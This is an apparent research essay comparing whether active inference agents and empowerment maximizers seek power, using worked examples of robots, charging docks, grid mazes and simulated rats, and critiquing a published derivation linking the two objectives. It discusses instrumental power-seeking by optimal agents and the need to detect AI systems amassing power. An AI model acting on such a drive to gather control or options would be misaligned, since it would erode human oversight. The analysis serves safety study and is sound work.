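# Do Active Inference Agents Seek Power as Empowerment Maximizers Do?

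## The two objectives and what counts as seeking power

Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent perceives, learns and acts by minimizing free energy under a model of its world. The agent plans by choosing courses of action that minimize expected free energy, a score that rises when predicted outcomes differ from preferred ones and when the agent expects its observations to be unreliable indicators of the state of the world. Empowerment measures how much an agent could change its surroundings in ways it could then perceive. An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks situations in which its actions can have the greatest distinguishable effect on the future.

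An empowerment maximizer seeks power, of a kind, by design. An active inference agent minimises expected free energy, which has no term for power. If it gathers options, resources or control, the cause must be its preferences, its drive to learn, or how it spreads probability over the actions it considers. On the practical side, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives, and that recognising an AI system that is amassing power requires some way to measure it.

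Empowerment is the older of the two ideas. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a utility function that would serve any animal or robot without redesign. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money in a person's bank account all bring more options. Planning by expected free energy came a decade later. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, trace it to a 2015 paper by Karl Friston and others. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, described both objectives within one formal loop of perception and action. They found that empowerment can replace expected free energy in the 2015 version of active inference without changing how the agent forms beliefs. A comparison can therefore change only the objective and hold the rest of the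 agent fixed.

### An agent that sees part of its world

Suppose a robot with a low battery knows of several charging docks. Whether a dock has power is a hidden *state*, because the robot cannot observe this directly. Each dock has a lamp that shows green or red, and the colour is an *observation*. Driving to a dock is an *action*. The standard formal model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists mainly of the probability of each observation in each state and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An active inference agent has its own version of this model and a probability distribution over the hidden states, which it updates with every observation.

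In active inference, a *policy* is a sequence of actions that the agent considers, such as driving to the north dock and then waiting. In reinforcement learning and in the theorems about power-seeking, the same word means a rule that maps states to actions. The difference matters for planning because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length (five available actions over five steps give 3,125 sequences), and a fixed sequence, unlike a rule, doesn't account for what the agent will learn along the way.

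Both objectives use three quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}[P\,\|\,R] = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{R(x)}.$$

The divergence between two distributions depends on their order. It is 0.74 bits from an even chance of green and red to 90% green and 10% red, and 0.53 bits in the opposite direction.

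*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

If someone flips a switch at random and the switch controls a lamp, the switch and lamp share 1 bit of information, but they share none if the wire between them is cut.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as a signal that it sends into the world, and its later observations as the signal that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities could produce:

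$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O).$$

Suppose a robot has four actions, each with a different result. If it chooses among them with equal probability, the observation has 2 bits of entropy and knowing the action removes all of it, so empowerment is $2 - 0 = 2$ bits. If all four actions lead to the same result, the observation has no entropy and empowerment is 0, even though the robot still has four actions. Empowerment is also 0 if each action produces one of four results at random with equal probability. The observation again has 2 bits of entropy, but knowing the action removes none of it, so empowerment is $2 - 2 = 0$. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, therefore describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability.

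*Empowerment – An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. It illustrates this with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. In such a maze, an agent with five steps can reach any of 61 cells from the middle of a large open floor, so its empowerment there is log₂ 61, or 5.9 bits. It can reach 21 cells from a corner (4.4 bits) and 6 from the closed end of a corridor (2.6 bits). An empowerment maximizer compares the empowerment of the states it can get to and moves to where it is high, so here it leaves the corridor and the corner for open floor. A state in which the agent has no influence has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to the agent's death and expect a maximizer to avoid.

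Klyubin and colleagues note that, besides moving, an agent can raise its empowerment by changing its own sensors and actuators so that it can do more or sense more of what it does. In their example, selection for empowerment would remove the eyes of an animal living in total darkness, unless the animal could produce a flash that it sees. The animal would then keep both its eyes and its ability to flash, whether or not flashing in the dark was useful.

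Empowerment measures what an agent *could* do. It is calculated by maximizing over every possible way of choosing actions, and the maximizing choice is used to score a state, not to predict behaviour. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), who include both Polani and Friston, call this potential empowerment in *Active Inference*. They distinguish it from actual empowerment, which counts only the actions that the agent's goals leave open. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball has great potential influence over where it goes next, but a player who wants to score and faces an open goal has only one option left, so actual empowerment is small. They also distinguish objective empowerment, computed from how the world really responds to actions, from subjective empowerment, computed from the agent's beliefs about how it responds, so an agent with a wrong model may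 pursue control that it will never have.

An empowerment maximizer seeks options but need not be curious. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment identifies good states once the agent knows how its surroundings work, but gives an agent in a highly empowered, mostly unknown place no reason to explore. Expected free energy differs because it includes a term that favors gaining information.

### Expected free energy

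An active inference agent represents its preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes instead of using a separate reward function. This distribution is called the *preference prior*, written $\tilde{P}(o)$ here, and it gives higher probability to outcomes the agent prefers more. Friston and colleagues define the cost of an outcome as its negative log probability under this distribution. Kiefer observes that in simulations the preference prior works much like a reward function. Unlike a reward function, however, it must sum to one, so preferring one outcome more means preferring the others less.

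The expected free energy of a policy $\pi$ is the sum of two terms, and lower is better:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Here $Q(o\mid\pi)$ is the distribution of observations that the agent predicts if it follows the policy. *Risk* is the divergence of those predictions from the preference prior. *Ambiguity* is how uncertain the agent would still be about observations if it knew the state that caused them, averaged over the states it expects to reach. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ambiguity with a person who has lost their keys at night and searches first under the streetlight, because the light lets them see whether the keys are there.

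The same score has a second form. A KL divergence from predictions to preferences splits into the negative entropy of the predictions and the expected cost of the outcomes. Put that in place of risk, and the entropies that remain are $-\big(H(O) - H(O\mid S)\big)$, which is the negative mutual information between hidden states and observations. So

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log\tilde{P}(o)\big]}_{\text{expected log preference}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)]\big]}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

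*Information gain* is how much the agent's beliefs about the hidden state change, on average, once it sees the observation. A policy scores well if it brings preferred outcomes, lets the agent learn something, or both. Friston and colleagues also include a gain for learning the model's parameters, such as how reliable a lamp is.

The robot can serve as a worked case. Its preference prior gives 90% to a green lamp and 10% to a red one. It knows that the home dock has power and that the lamp there is accurate. The north dock has an even chance of power and an accurate lamp. The south dock has the same even chance, but its lamp shows green or red at random. In bits:

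| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected cost of outcome | Information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home dock | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| North dock | 0.74 | 0 | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 |
| South dock | 0.74 | 1 | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |

The last column equals risk plus ambiguity, and also cost minus information gain. The north and south docks offer the same chance of green, but the north dock scores exactly 1 bit better because its lamp shows the robot whether the dock works.

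The two forms are equal only under certain conditions, which Champion, Bowman and colleagues worked out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. If the preference prior is over observations, as above, and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the forms are equal. Many active inference models instead place preferences on hidden states and measure risk as the divergence between predicted and preferred states. Risk over states plus ambiguity is then an upper bound on the second form, whose preferences over observations are derived from the preferred states and the sensor. The two are equal when each state produces an observation that no other state produces. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues place preferences on states, so they give the second form as a bound.

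The gap between the two versions can be large. For example, an agent might predict two hidden states with equal probability, have a preference of 90% for one of them, and use a sensor that reports the right state 60% of the time. Risk over states plus ambiguity is then 1.71 bits, while the corresponding score over observations is 0.99 bits. With this sensor, some preferences over observations also correspond to no preference over states. Champion and colleagues show that a preference of 80% for one reading would require the two states to have probabilities of 2 and −1. They also found that the literature derives the version with states from first principles, while the version with observations, from which all the usual forms follow, is justified by its intuitive appeal. Whether a claim about "active inference agents" holds can therefore depend on which version the agent runs.

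Both objectives contain a mutual information, but they use different variables. Empowerment is the mutual information between actions and observations, maximized over all ways of acting, while information gain is the mutual information between hidden states and observations under one policy. Suppose the home dock clamps the robot's wheels on arrival and never releases them. Over a horizon that ends with the next look at the lamp, $G$ for the policy of going to the dock is still 0.15, the best of the three. The robot's empowerment over its later observations, with the lamp fixed on green, is zero. Longer horizons and other preferences can change $G$, but the formula has no term for the options a policy removes. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues nonetheless claim in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all policies are equally risky.

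### From scores to a choice

An active inference agent does not simply take the policy with the lowest score. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function:

$$Q(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ is the *precision*, or inverse temperature. Here $G$ is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). At $\gamma = 1$, the three docks get probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. At $\gamma = 4$, they get 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01. At $\gamma = 0$, the scores have no influence and each dock gets 1/3. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* interprets precision as the agent's confidence in its prior beliefs about how it will behave, so a more confident agent chooses more deterministically.

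The agent must still get from policies to a single action. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), Da Costa, Parr and colleagues sum the probabilities of all policies that begin with a given action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Kiefer describes a variant in which the agent samples its action from those totals. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) scores single actions instead of whole sequences, adding to each score the discounted expected free energy of what follows, and shows how an agent behaves at several values of the inverse temperature. If the agent samples its action, the probability that it chooses the option giving it more power depends on both $\gamma$ and the agent's preferences.

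### What "power-seeking" can mean

People who ask whether an agent seeks power may be asking about its motive, what it acquires, or how widely the tendency holds. The answers to these questions can differ for the same agent.

An agent can seek power for its own sake or as a means to something else. An empowerment maximizer seeks it for its own sake, because its objective contains nothing else. (Salge and colleagues regard empowerment as a stand-in for preparedness, and preparedness as a stand-in for evolutionary fitness. That gives evolution or a designer a reason to install the drive, but the agent itself does not reason this way.) An active inference agent could want options as a means. For example, a robot that prefers green lamps may keep its battery charged because a flat one would put every lamp out of reach. The two motives lead to different behaviour when an agent has to give up options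 to get something else. Polani's footballer, who prefers to score, shoots and gives up the ball, while a player who maximized empowerment and had no wish to score would have reason to keep it. Salge and colleagues describe this as a limitation, since an empowerment maximizer will not go to the state a designer wants if that state is not highly empowered. Before an agent has to give up options, the two motives may produce identical behaviour, so observing that it keeps its options open does not reveal which motive it has.

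Empowerment formalizes the idea of having open options. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as a measure of the options "available and visible" to an organism. Resources are distinct from options, though they often provide them. Salge and colleagues begin with the example of a corkscrew, which people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. A corkscrew or a bank balance raises empowerment only as far as it widens the range of outcomes the agent can bring about and perceive within its planning horizon.

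Empowerment can also count options that are worthless to the person who has them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it with a second measure, the probability that a person would attain each goal in some set if they pursued it. They construct cases in which an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment chooses an interface with vast influence over details irrelevant to every goal, instead of one that would let the person achieve any of them. In their simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment and goal attainment were correlated with each other and with a third measure, how far behaviour reveals a goal, but the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time. High empowerment is therefore weaker evidence that a person can get what they want than that they have influence.

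"Power" most often means control over others, which neither objective mentions, but such control can enter through the channel from an agent's actions to future states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute one agent's empowerment by treating the other agent's behaviour as part of the world's dynamics, so an agent could raise its own empowerment by making others more responsive to its actions or by stopping them from interfering. Klyubin and colleagues' example of a chimpanzee with status and a wider choice of mates is a mild case. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) uses empowerment to measure an individual's control over future states, within a wider active inference account of social power. But influence through other people counts no more towards empowerment than any other influence, so a hermit in open country may have more empowerment than a king hemmed in by a crowd.

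One definition covers most of these cases while keeping them distinct. An agent seeks power when it chooses actions that keep or enlarge the set of futures it could bring about, whether as an end or as a means. Resources and control over others count to the extent that they enlarge that set. The definition doesn't specify whether those futures are useful to the agent, so that has to be judged case by case.

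A single simulation can establish that "this agent went to the open room", because the claim concerns one preference prior, one model and one environment. The general claim that "active inference agents seek power" also needs some account of which preferences and models such agents are likely to have. Alexander Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking are general in this way, since they describe what optimal agents do for *most* reward functions, in a precise sense of "most". For empowerment maximizers, the general claim needs little further argument, since they all share one objective and differ only in bodies, horizons and surroundings. Active inference agents share a formula, but the preference prior in it can vary from agent to agent. For example, the robot that prefers green lamps would accept the clamp at the home dock. If it instead preferred to see both colours equally often,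 the north dock's $G$ would fall to 0 and the home dock's would rise to 1 bit.

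## Preference priors: when goals lead to gaining or giving up options

An active inference agent can seek battery charge, money or freedom of movement even if its preference prior does not mention them. The agent scores whole sequences of actions by their predicted results, so it can favour a step that brings nothing it prefers if that step makes preferred results possible later. The same reasoning can lead it to give up all its options if doing so brings about what it prefers.

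### How a preference produces instrumental behaviour

An agent that plans several steps ahead scores each policy (here a sequence of actions) for risk and ambiguity at every step. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write a policy's expected free energy as the sum of these scores up to the planning horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

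Suppose a robot's preference prior gives 90% to seeing a green lamp and 10% to seeing no light. The robot stands in front of a green lamp with enough charge for one more step. If it stays, it sees green once, and then its battery dies and it sees nothing. If it goes to a charger in a dark room, it sees nothing for one step and green from then on. A certain sight of green has a risk of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and certain darkness has a risk of −ln 0.1, or 2.303 nats. The totals depend on how far ahead the robot looks:

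| Planning horizon | Stay at the lamp (nats) | Charge first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 2 steps | 2.408 | 2.408 |
| 3 steps | 4.711 | 2.513 |

A robot that looks three steps ahead goes to charge, although it has no preference about charge. Any planner that wanted green light and looked equally far ahead would do the same. Preferences differ between agents, and some lead to far more of this behaviour than others.

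### Absorbing goals, aversions and viable ranges

An agent may prefer an absorbing state, one that no later action can leave. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, simulated such a case on a frozen lake laid out as a three-by-three grid. One square held a frisbee and another a hole, and both were absorbing. The agent knew where the two squares were, but not at first which held the frisbee. It preferred the score for the frisbee to the score for the hole by about 3,000 to 1. When the frisbee stayed in one place, the agent averaged 99.88 points out of 100, usually reaching the frisbee in about three moves and staying there.

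An empowerment maximizer would have avoided both squares, because an agent that cannot leave a square has no influence there. The active inference agent had reason to keep its freedom of movement only until it reached its goal, so it protected the routes there and gave them all up when it arrived.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues then removed the preference for the frisbee and kept the aversion to the hole. The agent now avoided both absorbing squares and kept moving until the limit of 15 moves. They explain that, under the agent's model, the hole could still be in either square, and the agent had no reason to look for the frisbee. It therefore preserved its freedom of movement without preferring it, because either square that would have trapped it might have been the hole. Two reinforcement learning agents given the same aversion behaved the same way, so the effect comes from the goal and the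 layout of the lake and isn't specific to active inference.

An agent can also satisfy an aversion by doing very little. In *Sophisticated Inference*, a simulated rat disliked foot shocks, had no preferred location and placed no value on information. After one move it returned to its starting square, which it knew to be safe, and stayed there for the rest of the 64 moves. It kept its options but made no effort to add to them.

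Preferences for staying within a viable range come closer to open-ended resource seeking. Animals repeatedly need food, warmth and safety because their bodies use energy and their surroundings change. A robot could have a similar preference if its prior put most of the probability on a battery level between 40% and 80% at every time step. The battery drains, so risk accumulates under any policy that doesn't include a visit to the charger. The robot would return to the charger repeatedly and have reason to look after its wheels, keep the route clear and find a second charger in case the first failed.

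Even a preference for keeping the battery within a viable range isn't a preference for options. A dock that clamps the robot's wheels and holds its battery at 60% forever would fully satisfy it. This preference leads an agent to keep its options only while it must act to stay in range. The range also has an upper limit, so a larger reserve is worth having only to the extent that it makes a shortage less likely.

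A flat preference, which gives every outcome the same probability, removes the agent's goal. Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested such an agent on the frozen lake. It ended on the frisbee about half the time and in the hole about half the time. The two squares were equally informative, since reaching either one revealed both locations. The agent gave up its freedom of movement for information it could not use without a goal. Sajid, Ball and colleagues expect an agent like this to stop behaving purposefully once it has nothing left to learn.

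### Matching a distribution

A reward maximizer with a flat reward function is indifferent to everything. An active inference agent with a flat preference prior is not, because risk is expected cost minus the entropy of the predictions:

$$\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)]}_{\text{risk}} = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln \tilde P(o)]}_{\text{expected cost}} - \underbrace{H[Q(o)]}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

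Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent guided only by the expected log preference maximizes expected utility. The entropy term makes a risk minimizer behave differently.

Suppose there are two outcomes, good and bad, and the agent can observe which has occurred without error. With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, leaving the good outcome at a probability of 0.7 gives a risk of

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} = 0.154 \text{ nats}.$$

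The table compares this with other probabilities and with a much sharper preference of 0.999 for the good outcome. Scores are in nats, and lower is better.

| Probability of good outcome | Risk (preference 0.9) | Expected cost (preference 0.9) | Risk (preference 0.999) | Expected cost (preference 0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.154 | 0.765 | 1.462 | 2.073 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.367 | 0.692 |
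| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With the 0.9 preference, an expected-utility agent gains from every increase in the probability of the good outcome, so it prefers complete control. The risk minimizer gains by raising the probability from 0.7 to 0.9 but loses by raising it further. It would choose a 75% chance of the good outcome, which has a risk of 0.092, over a guarantee. This is a form of satiation. Past a certain point, the agent doesn't benefit from more control over the outcome and would give something up to avoid it.

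Sajid, Ball and colleagues write that a reward maximizer tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an active inference agent spends time in states in proportion to its preferences. The claim about active inference agents is true only of some of them. Expected free energy depends on predicted outcomes, not past ones, so a bad outcome scores no better after a hundred good ones. Suppose an agent with preferences of 90% for a good outcome and 10% for a bad one must choose between a policy that certainly brings the good outcome and another that certainly brings the bad one. The risks of the two policies are 0.105 and 2.303. If the agent takes the best policy, it chooses the good outcome every time. It divides its choices 90 to 10 only if it samples its policy at a precision of 1. At a precision of 4, it chooses the bad outcome about once in 6,600 decisions.

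Satiation therefore matters mainly when the world offers a gamble that the agent could leave alone or control. Its effect also depends on the source of the randomness. If the outcome varies because of a hidden state that the agent can observe, the figures in the table hold for the whole expected free energy. If the outcome varies because a faulty lamp flickers at random, ambiguity adds back exactly the entropy that risk subtracts. The total then equals the expected cost, and the satiation disappears.

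Under a flat preference, an agent that minimises risk can favour less control over more. Suppose a robot that likes green and red equally can go to a lamp with a switch that sets the colour, or to a dock that has power half the time and a lamp that accurately shows whether it does. The robot can predict the colour it will set with the switch, so the risk is 0.693 whichever colour it plans. At the dock, the two colours are equally likely, which matches its preferences, so the risk is 0. Empowerment ranks the options in the opposite order, because the switch gives the robot 1 bit of influence and the dock gives it none. An expected-utility agent with the same preferences would be indifferent.

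The entropy term is commonly read as a drive to keep options open. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, note that minimizing expected free energy maximizes the entropy of future states, and they connect this with keeping options open. They also show that as preferences sharpen, the agent comes to maximize reward, and that among equally rewarding action sequences it picks the one with the highest entropy of future states. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, derives expected free energy using a prior that favours policies with unpredictable future states, and describes this as a bias towards flexibility and against premature commitment.

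But these entropies are calculated for one sequence of actions at a time, so they measure how uncertain the result is once the agent has decided what to do. Empowerment over future states is the maximum of $H(S) - H(S\mid A)$, where the second term is the average of this uncertainty. The uncertainty that lowers risk in active inference is therefore subtracted in empowerment. Suppose two routes are equally rewarding, but one leads to a known room and the other leads at random to one of two equally good rooms. The tie-break selects the random route, which commits the agent less to any particular state but gives it no more control over where it ends up.

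The sharper the preferences, the less satiation remains. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues turn a reward function $R$ into preferences by making the probability of each state proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where a larger $\beta$ gives sharper preferences. Tripling $\beta$ turns a preference of 0.9 into one of about 0.999. The agent then has reason to keep increasing its control until the good outcome is 99.9% likely, and the penalty for going on to certainty is only 0.001 nats. For most purposes it behaves like the expected-utility agent. The preference of 3,000 to 1 on the frozen lake was even sharper.

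An agent that is easily satisfied about some outcomes can still have a strong reason to gain control because of others. For example, it might leave the colour of a lamp to chance but work hard to rule out a fire. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues argue that minimizing risk leads to choices that avoid disfavoured outcomes. If an outcome has a 10% chance of happening, the risk is zero when the prior also gives it 10%, 0.367 nats when the prior gives it 0.1%, and 1.056 nats when the prior gives it one chance in a million.

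### Planning far enough to take a detour

The robot in the first table went to charge only when it could look three steps ahead. *Sophisticated Inference* simulates the same effect on a larger scale. A rat starts at the entrance to an eight-by-eight maze and prefers to be near the centre. It knows which squares give a mild shock. At each move it can step one square in any of four directions or stay where it is.

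Friston and colleagues tested the rat with planning horizons of one, three and four moves. With a horizon of one or three, it walked towards the centre until it reached a barrier of shock squares, then stayed there. Every short excursion from that spot led over a shock or away from the centre, and the benefit lay beyond its planning horizon. With a horizon of four, it found the shortest path and reached the centre in eight moves, although some took it further away.

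An agent therefore has no reason to take an instrumental step, such as acquiring a resource, if the step pays off only after its planning horizon ends, however much it would value the result. How far ahead it must plan depends on its environment, and a longer barrier would have defeated the four-move planner too. By contrast, an empowerment maximizer with a short horizon values the range of outcomes within reach directly, so it doesn't need to foresee a use for any of them.

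The maze result is weak evidence about what is special to active inference. The rats in this version knew the maze and minimized expected cost, with no reward for information, so a conventional planner with the same costs and horizons should get stuck in the same place. The deeper search also took little computation. Of about ten billion possible paths over four moves, the program usually evaluated only several hundred because it dropped unlikely branches.

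In a second simulation by Friston and colleagues, a rat in a T-shaped maze could visit a mildly unpleasant spot to learn which arm held a reward. That mild unpleasantness was enough to keep a rat that planned only one move ahead from ever leaving the centre. A rat that planned two moves ahead visited the spot, learned where the reward was and collected it.

Depth is not enough if the agent doesn't yet know its surroundings, because distribution matching can then make an unknown route look better than a known one. Torresan and colleagues found this in a three-by-three grid. Their agents started in one corner, preferred the opposite corner, and had to learn where each move would take them. Of the 256 four-move sequences they considered, six reached the goal. Agents with one fixed preference for the whole trip came to assign some failing sequences a higher probability than successful ones.

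Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term, because a sharply peaked preference is closer to a spread-out prediction than to a confident prediction of the wrong tile. Suppose the prior gives 92% to the goal and 1% to each of the other eight tiles. A known route that spends three steps on non-preferred tiles, at a risk of 4.61 nats each, and then reaches the goal has a total risk of 13.9. If the agent knows nothing about a sequence and predicts every tile with equal probability at each step, the total risk over the same four steps is 7.6. Ranked by expected negative log probability under the prior instead, the known route would rank higher, with 13.9 nats against 16.4.

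So the entropy term can work against instrumental behaviour, which often requires the agent to pass confidently through places it doesn't prefer. The effect fades as the agent learns, since a failing sequence of actions loses its advantage once the agent knows where it leads. Torresan and colleagues describe the result as an implicit drive to try unfamiliar actions. Their agents still reached the goal in most episodes, partly because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that began with it, instead of following the single most probable sequence.

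A designer can also give an agent intermediate goals. Torresan and colleagues gave some agents a different preference for each time step, which together traced a path across the grid. When these preferences were sharp, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward, but they kept to the same route and learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but discovered all six routes to the goal, which Torresan and colleagues suggest might help them if one became blocked.

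Adding up the weights of sequences can lead an agent to give up options for no benefit. Suppose two docks both show green on arrival, and one of them clamps the robot's wheels. On the next step the robot can try to stay or to leave. At the clamping dock it sees green either way, while at the open dock it sees green if it stays and darkness if it leaves. With preferences of 0.9 for green and 0.1 for darkness, and a precision of 1, a sequence of green twice has a weight of 0.81, and a sequence of green then darkness has a weight of 0.09. The two sequences total 1.62 at the clamping dock and 0.90 at the open dock, so the robot chooses the clamping dock.

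The open dock scores worse because the sum includes a mistake the robot would have no reason to make. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of the standard scheme, which counts future actions that the agent would not go on to choose. Sophisticated inference, which plans recursively, can avoid it. If the robot expects always to take its best next action, the two docks have the same score, so it has no reason to choose or avoid the clamp.

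### Preferences that the agent learns

In all these examples, a designer sets the preference prior. De Vries presents preference priors as an advantage over reinforcement learning because they make preferences part of the agent's model of the world, with no separate layer of reward design. Torresan and colleagues argue that someone still has to specify which states the agent should prefer, and that this amounts to designing a reward function. They seem right, since moving the preference into the model changes how the agent uses it but doesn't settle where it comes from.

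An agent could instead learn its preferences from experience. Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested this on the frozen lake by starting the agent with no preference among positive, negative and neutral scores. The agent kept a count of each score it observed, and these counts determined its preferences. In some runs the agent happened to fall into the hole first. The hole was absorbing, so the agent kept observing itself there, came to prefer it and began to seek it out. In other runs it kept reaching the frisbee and came to prefer that.

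The counts can shift preferences quickly. Suppose each score starts with a count of one at every time step, and each episode adds one to the count of the score observed at that step. After five falls, the preference for a negative score late in the episode rises from one third to three quarters. When Sajid, Ball and colleagues let the agent learn about the lake and its own preferences together, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

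They count the hole-seeking agent as a success by the standards of active inference because it has settled into consistent behavior that it can maintain. They accept that this behavior would be undesirable in an agent built to solve a predefined problem. The result is striking for the question of power because the agent learned to prefer a state in which it had no influence. This kind of learning favors absorbing states, since an agent that cannot leave a state keeps collecting evidence that it belongs there.

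Learned preferences draw an agent towards familiar outcomes, and control matters only as far as it makes an outcome familiar. Sajid, Ball and colleagues describe these preferences as a record of the outcomes an agent can achieve, but the counts record whatever happened to the agent, including what it did not control. The agent will therefore come to prefer outcomes it cannot escape as well as those it reliably brings about.

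An agent that learns to prefer familiar states can still explore. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built Pepper, a preference-learning mechanism for agents that use neural networks and receive no reward in training or testing. They report that exploration can become an agent's main behaviour over time if it satisfies the preferences the agent has learned in an uncertain environment. This is consistent with how risk is measured, by comparing a policy's predicted outcomes with the agent's preferences. An agent that has met many different states learns a broad preference, which lowers the risk of policies with varied results.

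Later work has not settled how common either pattern is. In 2025, Torresan and colleagues left learned preferences to future research. De Vries's 2026 account keeps preferences separate from the agent's learned predictions, but it also penalizes policies whose predicted futures depart from what the agent has learned to expect. De Vries describes this penalty as an anchor that keeps plans close to experience. It would pull an agent towards the familiar even if its preferences never changed.

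A pull towards the familiar implies that an agent's history matters as much as its objective in determining whether it seeks power. An agent that has long had plenty of charge and free run of a building would come to prefer these conditions and try to restore them if they were lost. It would have much less reason to seek a second building. An agent that had spent the same time in a locked room might stay there even after someone opened the door.

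## Policy entropy and the claim that empowerment is a special case

An active inference agent's preferences give it reason to keep options open only while those options help it get what it prefers. Its softmax choice rule might give it a more general reason, because the rule spreads probability over several policies instead of settling on one. *Sophisticated Inference* (*Neural Computation*, 2021) uses this spread in an appendix to connect active inference with empowerment. It expresses free energy as risk minus empowerment, and on that basis claims that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which all policies are equally risky. If that were true in general, an active inference agent with weak preferences would seek power for its own sake.

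### How the appendix arrives at empowerment

The argument starts from *generalized free energy*, $F$, which scores a whole probability distribution over policies:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}[G(\pi)] - H(\Pi).$$

The first term is the average expected free energy of the policies. The second is *policy entropy*, the spread of the agent's probability over them. $\Pi$ is the policy as a random variable, and $S$ and $O$ are the final state and final observation. Favouring policies with low expected free energy lowers $F$, and so does spreading probability over more policies. The softmax with a precision of 1 minimises $F$, which then equals $-\ln\sum_\pi e^{-G(\pi)}$. One policy with an expected free energy of 1 nat gives an $F$ of 1, and two such policies give $1-\ln 2$, or about 0.31.

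The appendix then assumes a steady state, in which the final states no longer depend on where the agent started and their distribution matches the preference prior $P(s)$. To describe such systems it multiplies ambiguity by a factor $\beta$, defined as

$$\beta = \frac{H(\Pi\mid S)}{H(O\mid S)}.$$

The numerator is how unsure an onlooker would be about which policy the agent followed, knowing only where it ended up. The denominator is ambiguity. By this definition, $\beta$ times ambiguity equals $H(\Pi\mid S)$, so the appendix can put one in place of the other. It does this by swapping the probability of the observation given the state, raised to the power $\beta$, for the probability of the policy given the state. The free energy becomes

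$$F_\beta = \text{average risk} + H(\Pi\mid S) - H(\Pi) = \text{average risk} - I(\Pi;S).$$

The last term is the mutual information between policies and final states, which the appendix labels empowerment. If every policy is equally risky, the average risk is constant, and minimizing $F_\beta$ means maximizing the mutual information. *Sophisticated Inference* interprets this as keeping options open by avoiding places with only one "escape route".

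The algebra is correct, but the substitution equates two unrelated quantities. Ambiguity depends on the agent's sensors, while $H(\Pi\mid S)$ depends on how many routes lead to the same place. At a junction with four exits in thick fog, ambiguity is high, but $H(\Pi\mid S)$ is zero because each destination has a single route. In a well-lit corridor with four routes to the same end, ambiguity is zero and $H(\Pi\mid S)$ can be as high as 2 bits. Making the two quantities agree would require a new $\beta$ for each place, and in the corridor no finite $\beta$ would work. Ordinary expected free energy has a $\beta$ of 1, so for an ordinary active inference agent the substitution holds only where the two entropies happen to be equal.

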